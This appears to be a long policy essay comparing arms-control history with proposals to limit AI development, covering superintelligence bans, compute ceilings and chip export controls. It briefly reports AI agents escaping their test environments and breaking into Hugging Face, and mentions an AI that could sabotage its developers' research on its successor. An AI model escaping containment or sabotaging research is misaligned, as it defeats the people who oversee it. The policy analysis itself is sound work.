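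*MIRV* (1976), an official American history, opens by asking why the Soviet Union was paying for MIRVs when it faced no extensive missile defence. Imitation and the wish to threaten American silos seem more likely reasons than the treaty. In Arms Control Wonk (2016), Krepon cites the Soviet challenge and the decision to target enemy forces as similar causes on the American side. The ban on defences held, but it did not by itself slow the growth of offensive forces, because neither country's demand for warheads depended mainly on defences.

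### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the first deep cuts

If defences drive offensive building, a serious attempt to revive them should have set off another offensive buildup. Both governments predicted this after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983. Caspar Weinberger, his defense secretary, wrote in 1985 that even a probable Soviet national defence would require more American offensive weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that an American defence would force the Soviet Union to build up too. Each man had an interest in giving this warning, which helped justify his own forces' budgets and might deter the other side.

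SDI was a poor test of whether missile defences spur an offensive buildup. Its technology was not ready when Reagan left office, the ABM Treaty stayed in force, and the Soviet Union had no working defence to overcome. The number of Soviet warheads increased in the mid-1980s, but it had been increasing since 1974.

The dispute over SDI is better evidence of how the treaty affected reductions. For several years Soviet negotiators refused deep cuts unless the United States accepted strict limits on SDI. In September 1989 they agreed to sign START without settling what the ABM Treaty allowed, but warned that an American withdrawal would end their reductions. The warning was credible because a government that must get through a defence has reason to keep more missiles. The treaty may therefore have made the cuts of the 1990s possible, but it was clearly not enough to produce them, since arsenals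 had grown for nearly twenty years while it was in force. The cuts came only after Soviet politics and the Soviet economy had changed.

### After the American withdrawal

President George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left the following June. He said the treaty prevented defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The Arms Control Association notes that he had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments first, but never proposed any. The Clinton administration had tried to amend the treaty, but Russia was unwilling.

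The United States then built a small defence. It placed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and had 44 by 2017, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty had allowed at one site. Leaving the treaty mattered more for where the United States could put interceptors and what it could test, including missiles on ships, than for how many it could have.

Offensive forces did not grow in response to the US withdrawal, at least in number. In May 2002, after announcing the withdrawal, Bush agreed with President Vladimir Putin to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. The United States retired its last ten-warhead MX in 2005, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* cites reports that Russia kept only about 60 of its 308 SS-18s. These cuts are evidence against any simple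 claim that the treaty had been holding offensive forces down.

The withdrawal did lead both countries to lose START II's ban on land-based MIRVs, the weapons that most reward a first strike. Russia's parliament had made START II conditional on the ABM Treaty, and the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. The Nuclear Information Project's *To MIRV or Not to MIRV* instead attributes START II's collapse to the agreement of May 2002, and reports that the Pentagon then considered keeping several warheads on some of its 500 Minuteman IIIs. The Americans eventually reduced them all to one warhead each. Russia went on to deploy new land-based missiles with MIRVs, though it might have done so anyway, since putting several warheads on each missile was the cheapest way to keep up with the United States.

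### New Russian weapons and China's build-up

In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons and said Russia had developed them because the United States had abandoned the ABM Treaty. The weapons included Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Avangard entered service in 2019, and Putin announced successful tests of the other two in October 2025.

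The weapons' designs support his explanation better than his speech does. American long-range interceptors work in space, and all three weapons stay out of space for most or all of their journey. But 44 interceptors could not have stopped a Russian retaliation with hundreds of ordinary warheads, so Russia was at most preparing for much larger defences in future. Soviet engineers had also begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, when SDI was a threat and the treaty was still in force. Fear of American defences is therefore a plausible cause, though the withdrawal itself is a less certain one. Prestige and the interests of weapons designers may also have contributed.

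New START may have given Russia a second incentive to build Burevestnik and Poseidon, because the treaty didn't cover them, though it did cover Avangard when carried on a long-range missile. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* mentions experts who wanted later talks to cover such weapons. Russia has built few of them, so any diversion has been small so far.

China's expansion is much larger. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and in 2021 researchers found more than 300 new missile silos in satellite images. Chinese officials have long objected that American defences could weaken a small arsenal, and they are right about the arithmetic. If a first strike left China with 30 warheads that could reach the United States, 44 interceptors would matter a great deal. Yet the silos appeared about seventeen years after the first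 American interceptors. Maurer and Maurer think that China wants near-parity with the United States, which would require a build-up whatever defences the Americans had. The public evidence is not enough to tell how much each motive contributed.

### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 President Donald Trump changed American defence policy by ordering a shield against attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. He later named it Golden Dome, priced it at $175 billion and said it would be working within about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty had banned. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that enough orbital interceptors to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Russia and China jointly condemned the programme that month. Their new weapons were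 well advanced by then, so Golden Dome can't have caused them, although it may affect how many they build.

The limits on offensive weapons ended soon afterwards, when New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year after it expired, and warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement.

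Some American analysts already want to put several warheads back on each Minuteman III. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America’s ICBMs* argues that the United States must be able to target the growing forces of both Russia and China. It does not give enemy defences as the reason, and they also explained little of the American build-up after 1972.

For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits American and Russian missile defences or strategic warheads. If the planned Golden Dome becomes a large working system, Russian and Chinese decisions over the following decade will test the case for restraint far more directly than SDI or 44 interceptors could.

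## Proposals to bar superintelligence and leave other AI competition open

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so governments cannot count superintelligences as they counted battleships and missile silos. A ban has to limit something that already exists, such as large training runs, the computing power companies devote to research, or the use of one AI model to build the next. The choice of limit determines which parts of AI stay open to competition.

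### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out an early plan that does not rely on a treaty. They expect states to deter one another from reaching superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

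A government that sees a rival racing for superintelligence may fear that the rival will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate other states. Either fear gives the government a reason to sabotage the project, whether by secretly corrupting a training run or by bombing a data centre. If every power expects sabotage, none should attempt such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

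States would compete hard in everything else. They would adopt AI weapons, bring AI into military command, and use it to strengthen their economies. They would also make their own advanced chips to depend less on Taiwan, and try to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

The plan does not specify in writing which projects are forbidden and which are legitimate. A government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's data centre was serving customers, improving weapons or building superintelligence, which is difficult because the same chips can do all three. The military competition that the plan encourages could also be dangerous in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence effective. A state might gain some of these capabilities with AI well short of superintelligence. Any of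 them would make a first strike more attractive, for the reasons that led to the ABM Treaty.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to put such a ban into effect. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

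Their main limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could carry out smaller ones. Because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take, the draft sets a cautious limit, below the compute used to train some models already in public use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

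The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit would reinforce the limits on training. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, but about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore train modest models without being monitored but would struggle to train larger ones.

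Better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute, so a limit on compute weakens over time. The draft therefore restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Officials would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new algorithm needs no dedicated facility and may fit on a few pages. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions narrowly targeted but accept that they may have to expand.

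Of the proposals here, this one permits the least competition. Countries could compete to make the best use of existing AI and could train small models, but a company could not win customers by building a much better general model.

The United States and China would form the treaty's first executive council, and each would run its own checks on the other. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how the chips were being used. Sanctions, visa bans and export controls would pressure countries that refused to join. As a last resort, the members would disrupt a project themselves. This is much the same threat as in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that everyone would know from the published limit when it applied.

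Nearly every country has to join the ban, or the work will move abroad. By the draft's estimates, an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

Scher and his co-authors admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead and hurt financial markets, and that governments do not yet want it. They argue that the sacrifices are justified because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Readers who think the chance is far smaller will find these sacrifices hard to accept.

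### Slowing research while serving customers

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" the frontier, which means deliberately developing the most capable AI more slowly than possible. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Over the summer OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development.

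*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out several ways for the United States to begin alone. The first is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. A company could comply by using all its compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers.

A longer-lasting rule would fix how each company divides its compute. For example, at least 70 per cent would go to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else, including work on better models. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the division. They would not have to decide whether research really concerned safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from it. If a company used the safety share to improve its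 models, its rivals could learn how from what it published.

The naval treaties left each government to decide where to spend the effort they freed, whereas this rule directs most of it to customers. But a fixed share allows more research as a company's compute grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to improve its models, which the rule cuts to 5. If its total compute doubles every year, its 5 per cent will be 40 units after three years and 80 after four, more than the original 50. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure the capabilities of new models regularly and adjust the shares, which would solve this problem if the measurements were good and officials acted on them.

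As an alternative to fixed shares, they propose letting companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Companies could still train and sell newer models. The delay would slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one. It would also postpone the point at which an AI able to sabotage its developers' research could influence the design of its successor.

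The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from each company's work, and the law might, for example, require that risk to stay below 1 per cent per month. This would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer method, and it would let capabilities advance when there was strong evidence of safety. But a company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 per cent, slightly more than the chance of extinction that Scher and his co-authors reject. The project concedes that risk estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

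Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, thinks the United States could slow AI research without losing its lead to China. He would cap the compute that companies spend on research but leave them free to deploy AI. In his view, the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a gap that would take years to close.

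Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China spends half of its unit on research. If the United States also spends 0.5 on research, it has 8.5 left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack's figure of roughly 17 appears to come from this calculation, which assumes that American companies together spend only as much on research as China does. If four companies each spent 0.5, the United States would have 7 units left, still 14 times China's amount.

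He also estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. If so, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the same relation held for cuts, a company that gave up three-quarters of its research compute would still work at about half its old speed. The cap would do little harm to the United States partly because it would slow research much less than the size of the cut suggests, but that is a drawback if the purpose is to gain time.

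Parrack adds that speed has drawbacks too. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He also thinks the American lead means little while China can steal models or copy their abilities by training on their answers. Lifland and his co-authors say slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

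Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a possible law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, or even a company's internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

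The part most relevant to diversion is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei describes this as a spectrum, from using models to write code that filters training data, which AI companies have done for years, to an AI that might one day build its successor without any human understanding how. His limit would bar a company from using a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models during a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. The company could meanwhile sell the model and use it for other work, subject to the safety rules.

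Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's proposed waiting period but expects it to have a modest effect. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only significant ones. A company could try to avoid the limit by making many improvements, each slightly too small to count.

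Anthropic has begun two experiments. It is trying a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland estimates would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if continued. It also postponed one pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, by six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Such a short delay amounts to a forecast of diversion, since Anthropic's other research continued while the run was postponed.

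Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China and resume slowly only if the talks failed. He doubts that another year or two would make superintelligence safe, so he sees little hope in an American slowdown that China does not join. He and Amodei disagree more about how long the safety work will take than about waiting periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains instead that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encourages other companies to do the same.

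The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves open | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance | Chips, economic uses, military AI | Rival states, by sabotage |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research, unmonitored chips | Use of existing models, small training runs | A council led by the US and China, with inspectors |
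| Lifland and colleagues: shares of compute | Research outside the published safety share, to about 5% of compute | Serving customers, published safety research | The US government, through outside auditors |
| Lifland and colleagues: older models only | Use of models less than about nine months old for AI research | Training and selling new models | The US government |
| Parrack | Total compute for AI research | Deployment, including military uses | Not specified |
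| Amodei | Use of a much stronger new model for AI research in its first 60–90 days | Other uses, subject to safety rules | A qualified US agency |

Only the draft treaty would ban work leading to superintelligence for as long as the danger lasted. The domestic proposals would mainly delay that work, and their supporters can tolerate some diversion if the diverted efforts progress more slowly than those the proposals prevent.

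### What governments have agreed

President Trump resisted limits on AI in September. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on the 13th he played down the need for checks because he feared losing the American edge over China, and suggested that winning the competition would help to deal with the risks. On the 24th, before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that China took the same position.

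The United States and China did agree at the summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a channel for discussing serious incidents. Ben Berkowitz of Axios (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Such a channel may prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

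At home, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

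Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two leaders also wanted to keep people involved in military decisions. Beijing's published account is brief and adds little (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). A promise to keep people involved would restrict how armed forces use AI, however capable it is. The two governments have not agreed on any kind of AI that neither may build.

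Chinese views are also changing. Four days before Trump's remark, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article does not call for a slowdown, though, and may not reflect official policy. Chinese companies are openly discussing AI self-improvement, and Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

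American official language is easy to misread here because it now uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). A treaty that banned "super intelligence" in this sense would ban even spam filters. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general.

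The vocabulary may change again. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the American term (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models that have reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage is much closer to what a ban would need, though he did not say how to measure whether a model had reached that bar.

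In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Trump said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Why leave other competition open

Much of the case for leaving other competition open is political. A government that expects AI to drive economic growth and military strength will not give up all of it, especially if a rival might cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues think national strength will depend on how well a country adopts AI, and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this. Trump similarly fears losing ground to China. Under a narrow ban, governments would give up less and still have something to offer countries that join. Scher and his co-authors, for example, would give members of their treaty access to AI infrastructure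 for legal uses.

Leaving AI in use could also help safety. Amodei argues that the same systems will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Lifland and his co-authors want researchers to have more time to use capable models for safety research before much stronger ones arrive. A ban on all advanced AI would lose both benefits and give companies and customers far more reason to evade it.

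These arguments are convincing for uses that have little to do with building better general models, such as reading medical scans or forecasting the weather. They are weaker for three kinds of competition that most proposals leave open, because each can lead towards superintelligence.

Chips are the clearest case, because a data centre that serves customers can also train models. Japan had to fit new turrets to turn its light cruisers into heavy ones, while a company would mainly need to load different software. If 100,000 H100s each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty allows, in less than six hours. Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss it. Enforcing rules that leave deployment open therefore requires monitoring what the chips are doing all or nearly all the time. *Superintelligence Strategy*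 recommends some openness about data centres, but it also urges each country to compete in making chips, which would increase the number that someone could divert.

Banks and retailers buy AI coding assistants, and the skill they are paying for also helps to build the next AI. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Competition for ordinary customers would keep improving this skill even if the law barred companies from building superintelligence. A waiting period delays a company's use of each new model in its own research but does not stop the models from getting better at that research. Customers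 may be doing AI research too, so the 70 per cent share for serving them could include some of the work the rule is meant to slow.

Military AI would be hard to inspect because governments are least willing to admit inspectors to weapons laboratories. Exempting defence work, however, would give them a place to train a forbidden model. None of the American pacing proposals fully explains how auditors would treat military work.

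Some supporters of open competition have become more worried about self-improvement. Wang, whose 2025 strategy encouraged rivalry in chips and weapons, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Giella reports. The word "unconstrained" allows for a limit like Amodei's. Such a limit would differ from one on superintelligence itself because it would restrict a research method that companies already use in milder forms.

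Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The best known of these, the American-Soviet treaty of 1987, banned ground-launched missiles of this range and eliminated existing ones under close inspection, but left them legal on ships and aircraft. Anyone who copies it for AI will have to decide which kinds of AI development to exempt.

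The kinds of AI competition a treaty leaves open also affect who will sign it. Washington could accept Parrack's plan because the United States would keep its huge advantage in deploying AI, and Beijing would probably dislike it for the same reason. China would be accepting a limit on research, where it is only months behind, while deployment, where it is behind by nine to one, stayed unrestricted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also give Chinese leaders another reason to build their own chips as fast as they can.

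## Where AI effort goes when chips or training are limited

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips American companies can sell to China. This is the longest-running binding limit on AI. The rules set numerical thresholds, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, repeatedly built products that fell just below them.

### Chips designed to the threshold

The Commerce Department's first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic speed of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first threshold and exactly at the second.

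A chip below either threshold needed no licence. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In early 2023 it also slowed the links of its newer H100 and sold that chip as the H800. The H800 did arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, which the rule had kept out of China.

A second rule, issued on 17 October 2023, dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also took density into account, meaning the score divided by the chip's area, so that sellers could not supply the same computing power by selling more chips that were small and dense. The rule also covered many chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800, under lighter conditions. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that range.

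| Chip | Arithmetic score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it read from memory faster. During inference, when a model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 was therefore good for inference but poor for pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It also suited reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many trial answers and is then trained to produce more like the good ones.

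In April 2025 the government closed this gap by requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. But President Trump let H20 sales resume that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December he said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 per cent.

A January 2026 rule let officials approve chips case by case if they scored below 21,000 and had a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much as the H20, and has a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second. For each product, the rule also capped the computing power a company could ship to China at half of what it shipped to American customers. The earlier thresholds had not limited how many permitted chips Nvidia could sell.

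The United States imposed these controls to deny China a technology. China did not agree to them, and the United States did not limit its own chips. Nvidia built chips up to the threshold because those were the most valuable ones it could still sell, whereas navies built cruisers up to 10,000 tons because they expected their rivals to do so. The chips are therefore good evidence of how designers respond to a numerical limit, but weaker evidence of how two rivals would behave under a limit they had both accepted.

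Some Chinese effort went into domestic chips, although the government had been heavily subsidising the industry since at least 2014. When the H20 became available again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They evidently valued independence from American suppliers more than a modest supply of foreign chips.

Some of the effort also went into software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, the engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, to manage communication between chips and get more out of the links. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s. But every AI company wants to save compute, so the controls probably explain some of DeepSeek's specific methods better than they explain its interest in efficiency.

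### What a fixed ceiling on training compute permits

A threshold on training compute applies whatever type of chip a developer uses. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Like that order, the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold without forbidding anyone to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must test it and report serious incidents.

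In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that governments should use training compute as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before they start, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Capability and risk are much harder to measure. They also warned that better methods would gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and the danger it was meant to indicate. A ban such as the draft treaty's, at 10²⁴ operations, relies far more on that link than a first filter does.

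*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the link between training compute and capability weakens. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Within a family of models built by the same method, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope shows how much capability extra compute adds, and any improvement beyond that must come from better methods. The paper's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year.

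At that rate, after two years under a fixed ceiling, a developer can train a model that would once have taken 6 × 6 = 36 times as much compute. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would then allow models that used to require 3.6 × 10²⁵. To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 2.8 × 10²² over the same two years.

Small groups gain as well. The table shows how long someone with the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take to match a training run of 10²⁴ operations from two years earlier, if the yearly gain applied equally at every scale.

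| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent increase in the ceiling after two years | Time on 16 H100s to match an old run of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 4 years |
| 3 times | 9 | about 5 months |
| 6 times | 36 | about 40 days |
| 50 times | 2,500 | about 14 hours |

The threefold figure is an earlier estimate from 2024. The first and last rows are the ends of the range Ho and colleagues could not rule out. The range is wide because they had suitable data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The gains were four or five times a year in two families and twenty times in the third.

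A fixed ceiling would still slow AI progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year on their scale, while the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year. A ceiling would therefore have removed a little under half of that growth.

More recent disclosures suggest that a ceiling of 10²⁶ training operations would have removed much less. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer operations than that to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models, and Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower. The company thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single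 run.

### Whether capped experiments would slow the gains

The sum depends on researchers continuing to find better methods at the same rate, and they need compute to find them. Some methods help only in large models, and others look promising in small models but fail in large ones. If a rule stopped large experiments as well as large products, developers would have fewer ways to learn which methods work at scale. Ho and colleagues also note that efficiency may improve faster at large scales than at small ones. They lacked the data to check, but if it does, a low ceiling would prevent some of the gain.

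*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries needed. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty, so his institute would have welcomed evidence that caps on compute stop research. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

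Many of the discoveries took little computation. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. The draft treaty's ceiling is 25,000 times higher. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, used about as much computing capacity as 50 H100s.

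Barnett estimated that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

The study understates how much compute the research needed, because published papers usually leave out failed experiments and an innovation may need much larger tests before a company trusts it in an expensive model. It may also overstate how much a cap would slow research, since researchers with little compute would use it more carefully and might turn to ideas that need less. Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by importance, so the half that fit under the cap could account for much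 more or much less than half of the progress.

The finding may also soon be out of date. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations was growing about two and a half times a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would hinder research much more than it would have in the past. But Barnett's caps apply to all the compute a researcher uses over a period. A ceiling on each training run would not limit the number of runs, just as the naval limit on the size of each cruiser did not limit the number of cruisers.

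### Gains that arrive after pretraining

Researchers can also improve a model after pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and policy writers at Google DeepMind have explained why thresholds miss much of this improvement. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, probably built by giving the earlier GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

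Part of the improvement came from letting o1 think longer before answering, which uses compute after training. A limit on training compute also leaves this unrestricted, along with tools such as web search and programs that let a model write and test code.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining compute alone, because later training usually added only about 1 per cent more compute. That advice became outdated as compute for reasoning training grew, by Epoch AI's estimate, tenfold every three to five months. The European law does count later training, but it counts every operation equally, although one used for reasoning training can raise capability far more than one used for pretraining.

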